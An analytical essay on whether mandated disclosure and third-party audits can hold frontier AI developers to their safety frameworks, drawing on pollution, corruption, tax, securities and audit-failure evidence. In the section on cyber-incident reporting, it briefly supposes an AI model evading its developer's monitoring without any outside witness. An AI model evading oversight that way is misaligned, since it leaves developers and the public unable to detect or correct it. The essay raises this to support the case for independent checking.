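Illinois bars audit fees that depend on the audit's result. Brundage and colleagues think such a rule is necessary but not enough, because the auditor may still expect future work to depend on favourable findings. They also want auditors to avoid relying heavily on one client. Other professions often limit each client's share to 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees, but that limit would be difficult to meet in such a small industry. A firm that audited five developers for equal fees and had no other business would get 20 per cent of its fees from each.

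Developers can also shop for a lenient auditor, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a loosely worded commitment leaves room for disagreement, and each auditor independently has a 70 per cent chance of calling the developer's conduct a breach. With one randomly assigned auditor, the developer has a 30 per cent chance of passing. If it can consult three before hiring one, there is about a 66 per cent chance that at least one would pass it. This makes the published result much less informative, even though nobody has lied.

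Evaluators who take no fee can face similar pressure, because developers control their access to models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing that access or facing legal threats. An evaluator who wants to test a developer's future models may therefore soften criticism of the current one.

Brundage and colleagues list several other sources of funding for audits, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers and an industry-wide levy. They recommend none yet because there is little evidence on which works best. A trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat, which the next section describes, tested a change in who chose and paid the auditor. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or audit AI and could gain from a larger market for audits, although the paper's criticism of companies paying their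 own auditors doesn't obviously serve their interests.

Despite these problems, an auditor has an advantage over an ordinary reader because it can learn which records a competent developer ought to have and ask for them. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. This restores part of the unravelling argument, since the company can no longer hide a bad result by not mentioning it.

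### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think that lawmakers rely far too much on disclosure. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that mandated disclosure works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it clearly, and people notice it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. If each of these five steps succeeded 80 per cent of the time, all five would succeed together only about a third of the time.

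They also argue that disclosures accumulate. One privacy policy might be worth reading, but nobody has time to read all of them. Lawmakers keep adding more because disclosure looks like action, costs the government little and offends few people. The state AI bills fit this account fairly well, since legislators in California and New York dropped the audits and kept the publication duties.

Grossman identified a related problem in 1981. If buyers can sue over any important fact that a seller left out, the seller may protect itself by disclosing so much that the useful facts become hard to find. But he also saw a case for disclosure laws when buyers don't know what to ask. A house can have so many possible defects that it is easier to make the seller reveal the ones it knows about. Frontier models resemble the house in this respect, which is a reasonable argument for requiring developers to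 report known dangers.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider draw most of their examples from ordinary people dealing with documents such as loan agreements and medical consent forms. But a few experts could read a safety framework and warn everyone else, so the criticism of mandatory disclosure applies less strongly if those experts exist and somebody listens to them.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more favourable to disclosure in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They find that it can work when it fits into decisions people already make. Users must care about the information, understand it, receive it in time and have a real alternative. The company must then notice the change in users' behaviour and have a reason to respond. A rule can fail even if everyone reads the information, because they may be unable to act on it.

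### Who would use a safety framework?

Most chatbot users are poorly placed to act on safety disclosures. They can't judge a company's threshold for biological weapons, and switching to another company would barely change their own risk of dying in a catastrophe.

Business and government customers have more influence because they sign large contracts and can demand answers before they buy. But *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) studied the FactSheets in which vendors describe the AI systems they sell to governments, and found that many answers were general or read like marketing. Some vendors feared that public answers would help competitors. Others had built their products on another company's model and couldn't get the information themselves, so even a determined buyer may learn little about the underlying model.

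Independent researchers can understand a framework and notice when a commitment disappears from it, and journalists can publicise the change. Neither group can delay a release, so they depend on customers, investors or officials to react. Employees may be the best-informed readers because they can compare the framework with what they see at work. In California, some of them have legal protection if they report a violation.

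State attorneys general can sue, and an audit report would give them much of the evidence they need. Customers and investors could also check whether the auditor found a material breach, which is easier than judging the quality of a 60-page framework. The result could still mislead them if the companies had made very different promises.

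## Experiments on audits, inspections and public reporting

Economists have tested some of these predictions in field experiments, randomly choosing which firms or villages get a new kind of check. Random choice makes the groups similar at the start, so a later difference between them probably comes from the check. The subjects were factories, village road projects and taxpayers rather than AI companies. Evidence on publicity is weaker because governments usually start publishing results for a whole city or class of firms at once, so researchers have to find a comparison afterwards.

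### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, as a developer will in Illinois. Gujarat's written rules were stricter than those in Illinois. An audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed a false report.

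These safeguards did not work. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), engineering colleges remeasured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. Auditors working under the ordinary rules had reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges'. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

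The trial covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a two-year arrangement with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. The colleges rechecked a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning.
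4. In the second year, the fund paid by accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more honestly at the factories under the new arrangement, so the improvement can't be due only to better auditors joining it. Some false reporting continued, since the auditors' particle readings still clustered under the limit more than the colleges' did.

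Factories in the treatment group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audit visits. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings lowered the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

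The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. Factories polluting at more than ten times the limit received a closure warning or lost their utilities in over 70 per cent of cases, compared with under 10 per cent for those less than 50 per cent over the limit. The dirtiest factories therefore risked the most from an honest report, and they were the ones that reduced their pollution. Factories slightly over the limit could expect little more than a letter, and mostly kept polluting as before.

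Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize its timing. The parts also probably depend on each other. An auditor could accept a higher fee without reporting more accurately if nobody rechecked the readings, and rechecks would help less if the auditor still relied on the factory for future work. The researchers tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 per factory and a benefit of $7,300.

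Under both arrangements, the audit reports went to the regulator and the factory. Factories changed their behaviour without any publicity, because an official with real powers would receive better information.

### Why more inspections did little

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment, run at the same time, that tested whether the regulator could get similar results by sending its own inspectors more often. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for a random group of factories and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

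Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the extra inspectors mostly visited the wrong factories. When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, half got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might get ten. They estimate that inspections the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The estimate comes from an economic model fitted to the trial's data, so it is less certain than the direct result.

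Random checks helped in one trial and did little in the other because the first checked auditors' readings and the second checked factories. The college could remeasure any reading an auditor recorded, so every false reading risked detection. A randomly chosen factory is often clean, or its violation is too small for the regulator to punish. Even the regulator's own choices of factories could have been better, because it had poor information about pollution. Honest audit reports could supply that information and help inspectors decide where to go.

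This result gives some support to the European Commission's freedom to choose which AI models to evaluate. It also weakens the case for judging an enforcement system by how many checks it carries out.

### Village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in Indonesia that compared official audits with greater public scrutiny. It covered 608 villages on Java that were about to surface a dirt road with government money, typically around $8,900 per village. In each village, the team in charge had to explain its spending at open meetings before it could receive the next instalment. This requirement was a form of disclosure duty, but the villagers heard only the team's own account.

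Officials in 283 randomly chosen villages learned before construction began that the government's audit agency would certainly examine their project, whereas the usual chance was about 4 per cent. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting, so these villages got disclosure backed by an audit. In a separate experiment, Olken's staff distributed 300 or 500 invitations to the spending meetings in some villages. In others, they also handed out anonymous comment forms and read a summary of the replies at the meeting.

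To measure corruption, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads, estimated how much rock, sand and gravel the builders had used, and got prices for the materials from local suppliers. Workers reported their wages in interviews. The engineers also built four short test roads to learn how much material is normally lost without theft. Olken then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent.

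About 28 per cent of reported road spending was missing in villages that had not been promised an audit, compared with about 19 per cent in villages that had. The reduction was around eight percentage points in most versions of the analysis, but less than five in one. Engineers took the measurements before the final round of audits, and villages that had already had an interim audit did no better than the others. Officials seem to have stolen less because they expected an audit, rather than because an auditor made them correct something.

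The invitations raised attendance at the meetings by about 40 per cent, but missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The comment forms did no better overall. The invitations did reduce missing spending on wages, by 14 to 22 percentage points, but missing spending on materials did not change. Olken suggests that workers came to the meetings to defend their own pay, whereas the thickness of the gravel affected everyone, so no one in particular had a strong personal reason to raise it. Catastrophic AI risk is much more like the gravel because it is also spread across the public.

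Public scrutiny may be more effective than this comparison with audits suggests. About 15 extra people at a meeting is a mild intervention compared with a guaranteed visit from government auditors. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), a later analysis of the same experiment, found that the invitations and comment forms greatly reduced missing spending in villages without an audit, but had no effect where an audit was also coming. One interpretation is that the public checks less when it believes a professional is already checking. If the same happened with AI developers, a lenient auditor could be worse than none, because researchers and journalists might stop looking.

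The auditors rarely caught anyone stealing. They reported a problem in 90 per cent of the villages, usually a procedural one such as a missing receipt or a contract awarded without proper tenders. Almost a fifth of the money still disappeared in villages that knew an audit was certain. Audits appear to have worked best where the village head faced an election within two years. The share of money that went missing in those villages fell to about 6 per cent, which suggests that a published finding matters more when the audience can punish someone for it.

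Some officials may have switched to a form of favouritism that the auditors did not examine. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in other villages. Officials might have hired relatives because they were reliable workers, but Olken found some evidence against this. Similarly, officials had cheated all along on the quantities of materials but almost never on prices, which anyone could check with a supplier.

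### Income that somebody else reports

*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) examines what can happen when an outsider supplies tax information from the start, using records from a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

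Employers and banks report much of Danish income directly to the tax authority. Taxpayers evaded almost no tax on that income but a substantial amount on income that only they reported. The earlier audits and the letters led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on third-party-reported income, where there was little evasion to prevent.

The experiment randomized who was audited but not whose income was reported by a bank or employer, and shopkeepers may differ from salaried workers in other ways. Even so, the gap is hard to explain by differences in honesty alone, and people changed their reporting of the two kinds of income differently under the same threat.

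A comparable record for AI would be one that another company creates in its ordinary business. If an outside laboratory ran a developer's biological tests and sent a dated copy of each result straight to the regulator, a developer that had tested only nine of its ten models could not easily claim to have tested the tenth. A cloud company could also report how much computing power it had sold for a training run. This would work less well for developers that run their own tests in their own data centres, because few outsiders would have anything to report.

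### Restaurant grades and water reports

The best-known evidence for public disclosure comes from restaurants. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window, based on a health inspector's score. Inspectors were already scoring restaurants, so the reform added publicity to an existing official check.

Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) reported that inspection scores rose after the change and that customers became more sensitive to hygiene. Restaurants with an A gained 5.7 per cent in revenue, while those with a C lost 1 per cent. The study also found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell 20 per cent compared with the rest of California.

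Later research did not support the finding that the grades reduced illness. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) used more hospital data and added illnesses that doctors must report by law. They point out that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history hit Southern California before Los Angeles introduced the grades, so illness would have fallen there as the outbreak ended, even without the grades. When they ran the same comparison for other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, they found a similar apparent effect.

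The rise in scores is harder to interpret. Restaurants may have become cleaner in ways that had little effect on hospital admissions. Inspectors may also have become more generous once a restaurant could lose its A over a single point. The Gujarat auditors' readings show how easily results can cluster on the favourable side of a threshold when the person measuring knows where it is. If the inspectors themselves produce the scores and the only independent measure shows no improvement, the scores are weak evidence of a change in safety.

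Public reporting has had more encouraging results for drinking water. Since the late 1990s, American law has required water suppliers to send customers a yearly report on contaminants and violations. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead, in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), followed 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Among larger suppliers, which had to mail the report directly to customers, the rule reduced total violations by 30 to 44 per cent and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 per cent.

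Customers had almost no choice of water supplier, so the reports probably worked through complaints, local politics or managers' embarrassment. This is relevant to AI because most people can't escape a catastrophic risk by changing provider either. But suppliers were not randomly assigned to the large and small groups, so other changes could have affected the two groups differently. The study also counts recorded violations rather than illness. Suppliers usually collect their own samples, which gives them some control over what the laboratory tests.

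### Which results involved checked disclosure

The studies differ in who checked the information and who then received it.

| Study | Who supplied or checked the information | Who received it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditors | Assigned auditors, rechecked by colleges | Regulator and factory | False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, and pollution fell |
| Gujarat inspections | Government inspectors | Regulator | Compliance rose slightly |
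| Indonesian audits | Government auditors | Government and villagers | Missing spending fell by about eight percentage points |
| Indonesian meetings | The team spending the money | Villagers | No clear overall change |
| Danish tax | Employers and banks | Tax authority | Almost no evasion on income they reported |
| Los Angeles grades | County inspectors | Customers | Scores rose, but the fall in illness did not hold up |
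| Massachusetts water | Suppliers' samples, under official testing rules | Customers | Recorded violations fell by 30 to 44 per cent |

The Indonesian audits and the restaurant grades were clearly cases of independently checked disclosure. The water reports were only partly so, because the supplier took the samples but did not decide what counted as a violation. The success of these programs is therefore poor evidence for a law under which a company describes its own safety practices and nobody measures anything.

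Only the Indonesian meetings tested what happens when more people hear an unchecked account, and the average effect was small. This was a single experiment on village roads, and a re-analysis was more favourable to public scrutiny, so the case against unchecked disclosure is far from proved. The evidence that outside checks can change behaviour is better, because it comes from randomised trials that measured actual pollution and building materials. Checking worked without publication in Gujarat, but the Indonesian audits came with a public reading, and it is not known how much of the effect was due to each.

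### What carries over to frontier developers

The Gujarat trial is a strong warning against having companies pay their own auditors, and its remedies could be adapted to AI. A state agency could assign auditors to developers and pay the auditors from an industry levy. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the safety tests that each auditor had approved. If the auditor had accepted a score of 30 per cent on a biological test and the second team got 60 per cent, the agency would have a reason to investigate.

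The remedies depend on having a true reading to check audits against. Two laboratories measuring the same waste water should get similar results, but two expert teams might honestly disagree about whether a model's safeguards would stop a skilled attacker, and neither would know who was right. A bonus for matching the second team's opinion could teach auditors to guess what other auditors will say. Rechecks therefore suit compliance audits and repeatable tests much better than broad safety assessments.

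Frontier AI may also have too few auditors for random assignment. Between 34 and 42 audit firms took part in each year of the Gujarat trial. If only five firms could audit a frontier developer and three of them already worked for it, only two would be left to choose from at random.

Honest reports changed factories' behaviour only where the regulator was likely to punish the factories. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at least once to about one in ten of them. A maximum fine of $1 million would not deter a frontier developer as strongly, but the threat of being forced to withdraw its model from the European market might.

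None of these trials tested the Illinois arrangement, in which the audited firm writes its own standard. Factories, for example, could cheat on their measurements but not change the pollution limit.

Pollution happens every day, so researchers could see within two years that it had fallen. AI catastrophes are too rare to count in that way, so an auditor would have to look at precautions instead. In the Indonesian trial, villages with better paperwork scores from the auditors also had less money missing, so routine records were some guide to the underlying conduct. Nobody has yet shown the same link between a developer's compliance records and the danger posed by its models.

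Researchers also could not easily repeat these trials with frontier developers. Suppose six companies took part and three were randomly assigned to a new kind of audit. There are 20 ways to choose the three, so even if the audits had no effect, there would be a 1-in-20 chance that all three audited companies did better than every company in the other group. Randomly auditing some of each company's models would give a larger sample, but staff who expected an audit of one model might take more care with all of them. Olken assigned audits to whole subdistricts to avoid such spillover between neighbouring villages, but spillover would be much harder to prevent inside one company.

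## Evidence from securities regulation

American securities law has applied disclosure and verification duties to thousands of listed companies for decades, a far larger sample than frontier AI could offer. Congress has also exempted smaller companies from part of the verification duty, so researchers can compare companies that only assess themselves with companies whose auditors also assess them. Congress did not choose the exempt companies at random, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the trials in Gujarat and Indonesia.

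### Disclosure, then an audit

A company listed in the United States must file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. It must also report certain events, such as a correction to published accounts, without waiting for the next regular report. An independent accounting firm must audit the annual accounts and give an opinion on whether they contain material errors. The company chooses and pays that firm, as a developer will in Illinois, but since 2002 a committee of independent directors has had to do the hiring.

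The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 extended this arrangement from the accounts to the internal controls behind them, the procedures meant to prevent or catch errors and fraud. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, explains the two parts of Section 404. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess each year whether the company's controls over financial reporting are effective, and to publish their conclusion. They can't call the controls effective if there is a material weakness, a flaw that could reasonably let a significant error into the accounts. Section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to test the controls and give its own opinion.

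Suppose a company requires a second employee to approve every payment above $10,000. Its managers check 40 payments, find two signatures on each, and report that the control works. The auditor tests a different sample and finds that one employee made five payments with a colleague's password. The auditor must also assess the control's design. An exemption for the finance director could be a material weakness even if everyone followed the rule.

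Like a financial auditor, an Illinois auditor will examine a developer's internal controls, but a financial auditor can also report that a control is inadequate even if the company has kept all its promises.

Some companies do not need the auditor's opinion on their controls. The main exemption covers companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands and, since 2020, those with up to $700 million if their annual revenue is below $100 million. Many newly listed companies are exempt for up to five years. All of these companies must still assess their own controls and have their accounts audited, so even exempt companies face much closer outside scrutiny than a developer in California.

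### Who finds the weaknesses

In *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies* (2011), Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham used audit firms' records from the first years of the law to study who found problems in companies' internal controls and how serious they were judged to be. The records included minor problems that companies never had to publish. Auditors had found about three quarters of the deficiencies that the companies had not yet fixed, usually by testing controls. Managers tended to rate problems as less serious than the auditors did.

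A company must disclose a material weakness in its financial controls but need not disclose a lesser deficiency, so a manager who underrates the severity of a problem also keeps it from investors. AI developers make a similar judgment when they decide whether an event is a critical safety incident.

The three-quarters figure probably overstates how much would go unnoticed without auditors. Managers who expect an audit may check less carefully themselves, and many companies were still learning how to do the assessment.

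### What happened at the $75 million line

The small-company exemption began as a series of postponements. Iliev's *The effect of SOX section 404* (2010) used the $75 million threshold to compare companies of similar size that faced different rules. The companies that had to comply reported more conservative earnings, meaning they were more cautious about counting uncertain gains as profit. Compliance was also costly, and on balance it reduced the market value of small companies.

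American companies below the size threshold could postpone both the self-assessment and the audit required by section 404, so comparing them with larger American companies can't separate the effects of the two. Iliev also studied foreign companies with less than $700 million in publicly held shares, which could postpone only the audit.

Some companies appear to have kept the value of their public shares just under $75 million to avoid the rules. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal to widen the exemptions, reviews the research on this. One study found this bunching mostly between 2003 and 2009, and almost none from 2010 to 2015. Another found it at three thresholds and concluded that companies had mainly replaced shares with debt. A company willing to rearrange its finances to avoid an audit may not be typical,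 which makes comparisons near the threshold less reliable.

The fall in market value is serious evidence against section 404, because shareholders both pay for the audit and receive its protection. If they valued the protection at more than its cost, the shares should have risen. The same test would not work for an audit of catastrophic AI risk, because most of the people the audit protected would own no shares in the developer.

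The early costs were also unusually high. In 2007 regulators revised the auditing standard to remove procedures they considered unnecessary. GAO examined 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023 and found that the median audit fee rose by $219,000, or 13 per cent, in the year of the change. For an AI developer with $500 million in revenue, that increase would be about 0.04 per cent of revenue. An audit of a safety framework could cost much more, because the auditor would have to work out how to conduct it.

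### What exempt companies fail to report

*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) examined companies exempt from having an auditor assess their internal controls. According to a summary on the legal site freewritings.law (2018), it estimated that about 9.3 per cent of exempt companies that called their controls effective in fact had ineffective ones, and that the share would have been 5.8 per cent with an auditor's opinion. Outside checking therefore seems to prevent a little over a third of these false reports.

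From 2007 to 2014 the exemption saved companies $388 million in audit fees. But Ge and colleagues estimated that companies lost $719 million in operating performance because they had not fixed weaknesses they had failed to report. A company with poor inventory records, for example, might keep ordering goods it already had. Share prices also took longer to reflect the unreported weaknesses, which delayed a $935 million fall in market value.

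These figures do not clearly favour the audit. The $935 million is largely a transfer, since people who sold overpriced shares gained what the buyers lost. The $719 million is a real loss, but an audit might not have prevented all of it. If the figure covers all the suspected misreporting and audits would have stopped only a third or so, they would have prevented about $270 million in losses, less than the fees saved. The estimates also depend on the method used to identify companies that had misreported, because nobody had audited those companies' controls.

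More recent evidence is less favourable to the audit. McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit*, studied the companies that became exempt in 2020. Many stopped getting the auditor's opinion, but they did not report fewer material weaknesses than comparable companies that still needed the opinion, and the quality of their accounts did not measurably fall. The same researchers had earlier studied the $75 million threshold and found no benefit from the audit, either in more informative control reports or in more reliable accounts, as they wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

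Self-assessment may also reduce misstatements without an audit of the controls. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* compared companies with market values below $150 million. When the smallest ones had to start assessing their own controls, their risk of material misstatement fell more than it did at slightly larger companies whose controls were already audited. This is some of the best evidence for a disclosure duty, because the only new requirement was for managers to assess their own procedures and publish a conclusion. But companies that start with more errors have more room to improve, and an auditor was still examining the financial accounts.

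The studies may disagree partly because ordinary audits have changed. Auditors now have to consider a company's controls when they plan an audit of its accounts, even if they give no separate opinion on those controls, so a separate opinion adds less than it did in 2004. The companies exempted in 2020 also had little revenue, which made their accounts relatively simple, and most had been through recent audits whose effects could last. An AI developer that has never had an outside check is more like a company before Sarbanes-Oxley than one whose auditor has stopped giving a separate opinion on its controls.

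### What companies do about a published weakness

Disclosing a weakness does not guarantee that the company will fix it. According to the SEC, about a quarter of the smallest companies, nearly all of which are exempt from the audit of controls, reported ineffective controls every year from 2021 to 2024. The share was 4.2 per cent among mid-sized companies and 0.4 per cent among the largest. Small companies have less money and fewer accountants, so the missing audit can't explain the whole gap. Still, investors could read the same admission four years in a row without getting the company to act on it.

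Investors seem to reward companies substantially when an auditor checks their disclosures and confirms an improvement. One study in the SEC's review followed companies that had reported deficiencies and later received a clean opinion from their auditor. Their cost of equity, the return investors demand for holding the shares, fell by an average of 1.51 percentage points around the time they published the opinion.

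Yet fewer than 6 per cent of exempt companies voluntarily obtained the audit in 2024. The SEC takes this as a sign that most of them expect the cost to outweigh the benefit, but also notes that companies may ignore benefits to the wider market. California could have the same problem, because its verification organisations depend on developers volunteering.

A clean opinion on a company's controls is also far from a guarantee that its accounts are correct. GAO describes a 2023 study of companies that had to correct their accounts. Auditors had warned of ineffective controls at 34 per cent of them, while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. The other 66 per cent had received a clean opinion, which the auditors revised only after the problem became public. Another study found that auditors had reported material weaknesses before 36 of 127 frauds.

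### When mine safety records reached investors

Financial filings can also change behaviour that has little to do with accounting. Since 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act has required listed companies that own mines to include their safety violations in their reports to the SEC. Federal inspectors had issued citations for these violations, and the government already published them elsewhere. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, could therefore measure the effect of giving verified information to a new audience.

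Christensen and colleagues compared mines belonging to SEC-registered companies with other mines. After the change, the registered companies' mines had fewer citations and injuries, but their labour productivity also fell. An earlier conference version of the study estimated that citations and injuries each fell by about 11 per cent. Another working version, covering 151 mine owners, estimated a 13 per cent fall in injuries, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. The lower productivity makes it more plausible that the mines changed how they worked, since extra precautions take time.

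Investors probably paid more attention once the records appeared in documents they already read. Under the law, a company must also file a prompt report when inspectors issue an imminent danger order, which requires it to clear part of a mine. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an early version of the research, found that such reports coincided with an average fall of 0.39 per cent in the company's value. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $39 million, far more than the maximum fine for a violation under any of the state AI laws.

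Large listed mine owners might have improved safety without the new rule. In April 2010, three months before Congress passed it, an explosion at a mine owned by the listed company Massey Energy killed 29 people. This gave investors and managers at similar companies an obvious reason to pay more attention to safety. Mine operators also report their own injuries, so some of the fall in injuries could reflect less reporting, although citations, which inspectors issue, fell too.

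The study is strong evidence that publicity can add to the effect of an existing check, but, like the results for restaurants and drinking water, it offers little support for disclosure that nobody has verified. An equivalent rule for AI would require a listed developer to include an auditor's findings in its annual report, where investors would see them alongside its profits.

### Cyber incidents that companies judge for themselves

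The closest counterpart to the AI incident reports is a rule on cyberattacks that the SEC adopted in July 2023. It required a listed company to disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that the incident was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company had to decide without unreasonable delay, and its disclosure had to describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact. The US Attorney General could postpone disclosure to protect national security or public safety.

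Unlike incident reports under the state AI laws, these filings are public. But in both systems the company decides whether an event is serious enough to report, and nobody has to review the events it doesn't report.

Earlier research gives some reason to distrust companies' decisions about which cyber-attacks to disclose. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that companies had disclosed voluntarily with attacks that outsiders had uncovered later. Share prices fell by about 0.7 per cent when a company disclosed an attack itself, but by about 3.6 per cent in the month when outsiders uncovered one. The paper concludes that managers had withheld the more serious attacks, though investors may have been punishing the concealment as well as the attack.

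The 2023 rule produced more reports, but many contained little information. The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed 75 filings by 48 companies in a 2024 report and found that fewer than one in ten described a material impact. A company may not yet know the damage a few days into an investigation. Some companies also seem to have reported incidents before deciding whether they were material. In May 2024 an SEC official asked companies to report such incidents under a different part of the form. The number of filings is therefore a poor guide to the number of serious attacks.

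Regulators have sometimes checked these statements afterwards. In October 2024 the SEC penalised four technology companies over their statements about a hacking campaign that had reached them through SolarWinds software. One of them, Unisys, agreed to pay $4 million. It had described its cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions. The SEC found these cases by investigating companies that the campaign might have affected, several years after the attacks.

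Cyberattacks also have witnesses outside the company. In November 2023 a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that its victim, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the attack. If an AI model evades its developer's monitoring without reaching anyone else's systems, the incident may have no outside witnesses.

### How auditors missed Enron and Wirecard

Enron, an American energy company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million over several years. It had moved debts and losses into partnerships, some of which its finance chief ran. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts every year.

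Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for other work for the company. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off the account. After Enron collapsed, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and stopped auditing.

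Exposure ruined Andersen, but the prospect of it had not prevented the audit failures at Enron. The partners who worked on Enron gained from keeping a very large client, while the whole firm bore the consequences of failure. Congress responded in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act by barring auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The Illinois act has no comparable list of prohibited services.

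Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after its auditor, EY, refused to approve its latest accounts. EY could not confirm the existence of €1.9 billion that Wirecard claimed to hold in the Philippines, and the money almost certainly wasn't there. EY had given the company clean opinions for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that from 2016 to 2018 EY had relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee to show that a bank in Singapore held large sums, instead of asking the bank.

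Germany's financial regulator had also misjudged Wirecard. Journalists at the Financial Times had questioned the company's accounts for years, and in 2019 the regulator filed a criminal complaint against two of them. Their reporting led Wirecard's board to hire a second accounting firm, KPMG, for a special investigation. KPMG said in April 2020 that it could not verify much of the company's reported business, and two months later EY, the company's auditor, refused to sign off on its 2019 accounts.

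Disclosure let the journalists compare Wirecard's published accounts with what they found at its offices and business partners, but they had no right to see its bank records. It took an accountant with access to those records to settle the matter. An AI auditor should likewise obtain test results directly from the system or laboratory that produced them, because a developer could edit a spreadsheet of results as easily as Wirecard could supply a screenshot.

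### Checking the auditors

After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee auditors. The board is a private non-profit supervised by the SEC. It registers audit firms, sets their standards, inspects their work and can discipline them. Most of its funding comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers, so an audit firm can't punish it for a critical report by withholding payment. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

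The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors review selected audits to check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. They found too little evidence in 46 per cent of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. The board deliberately picks many of the riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. An audit with too little evidence can also reach the right conclusion by luck. Even so, the rates are high for an industry that had been inspected for two decades.

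Inspections seem to make auditors stricter. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox, in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017), followed audit firms whose inspection reports had criticised their work on internal controls. Firms with more deficiencies then gave more adverse opinions, including to clients whose accounts at the time were later found to be wrong. Their fees also rose, which suggests they were doing more work.

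Some foreign governments barred the PCAOB from inspecting local firms that audited companies listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) compares these firms with foreign auditors that the board could inspect. The auditors open to inspection reported more material weaknesses and gave more warnings that a client might fail, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but the result fits the Indonesian trial, where officials stole less because they expected an audit.

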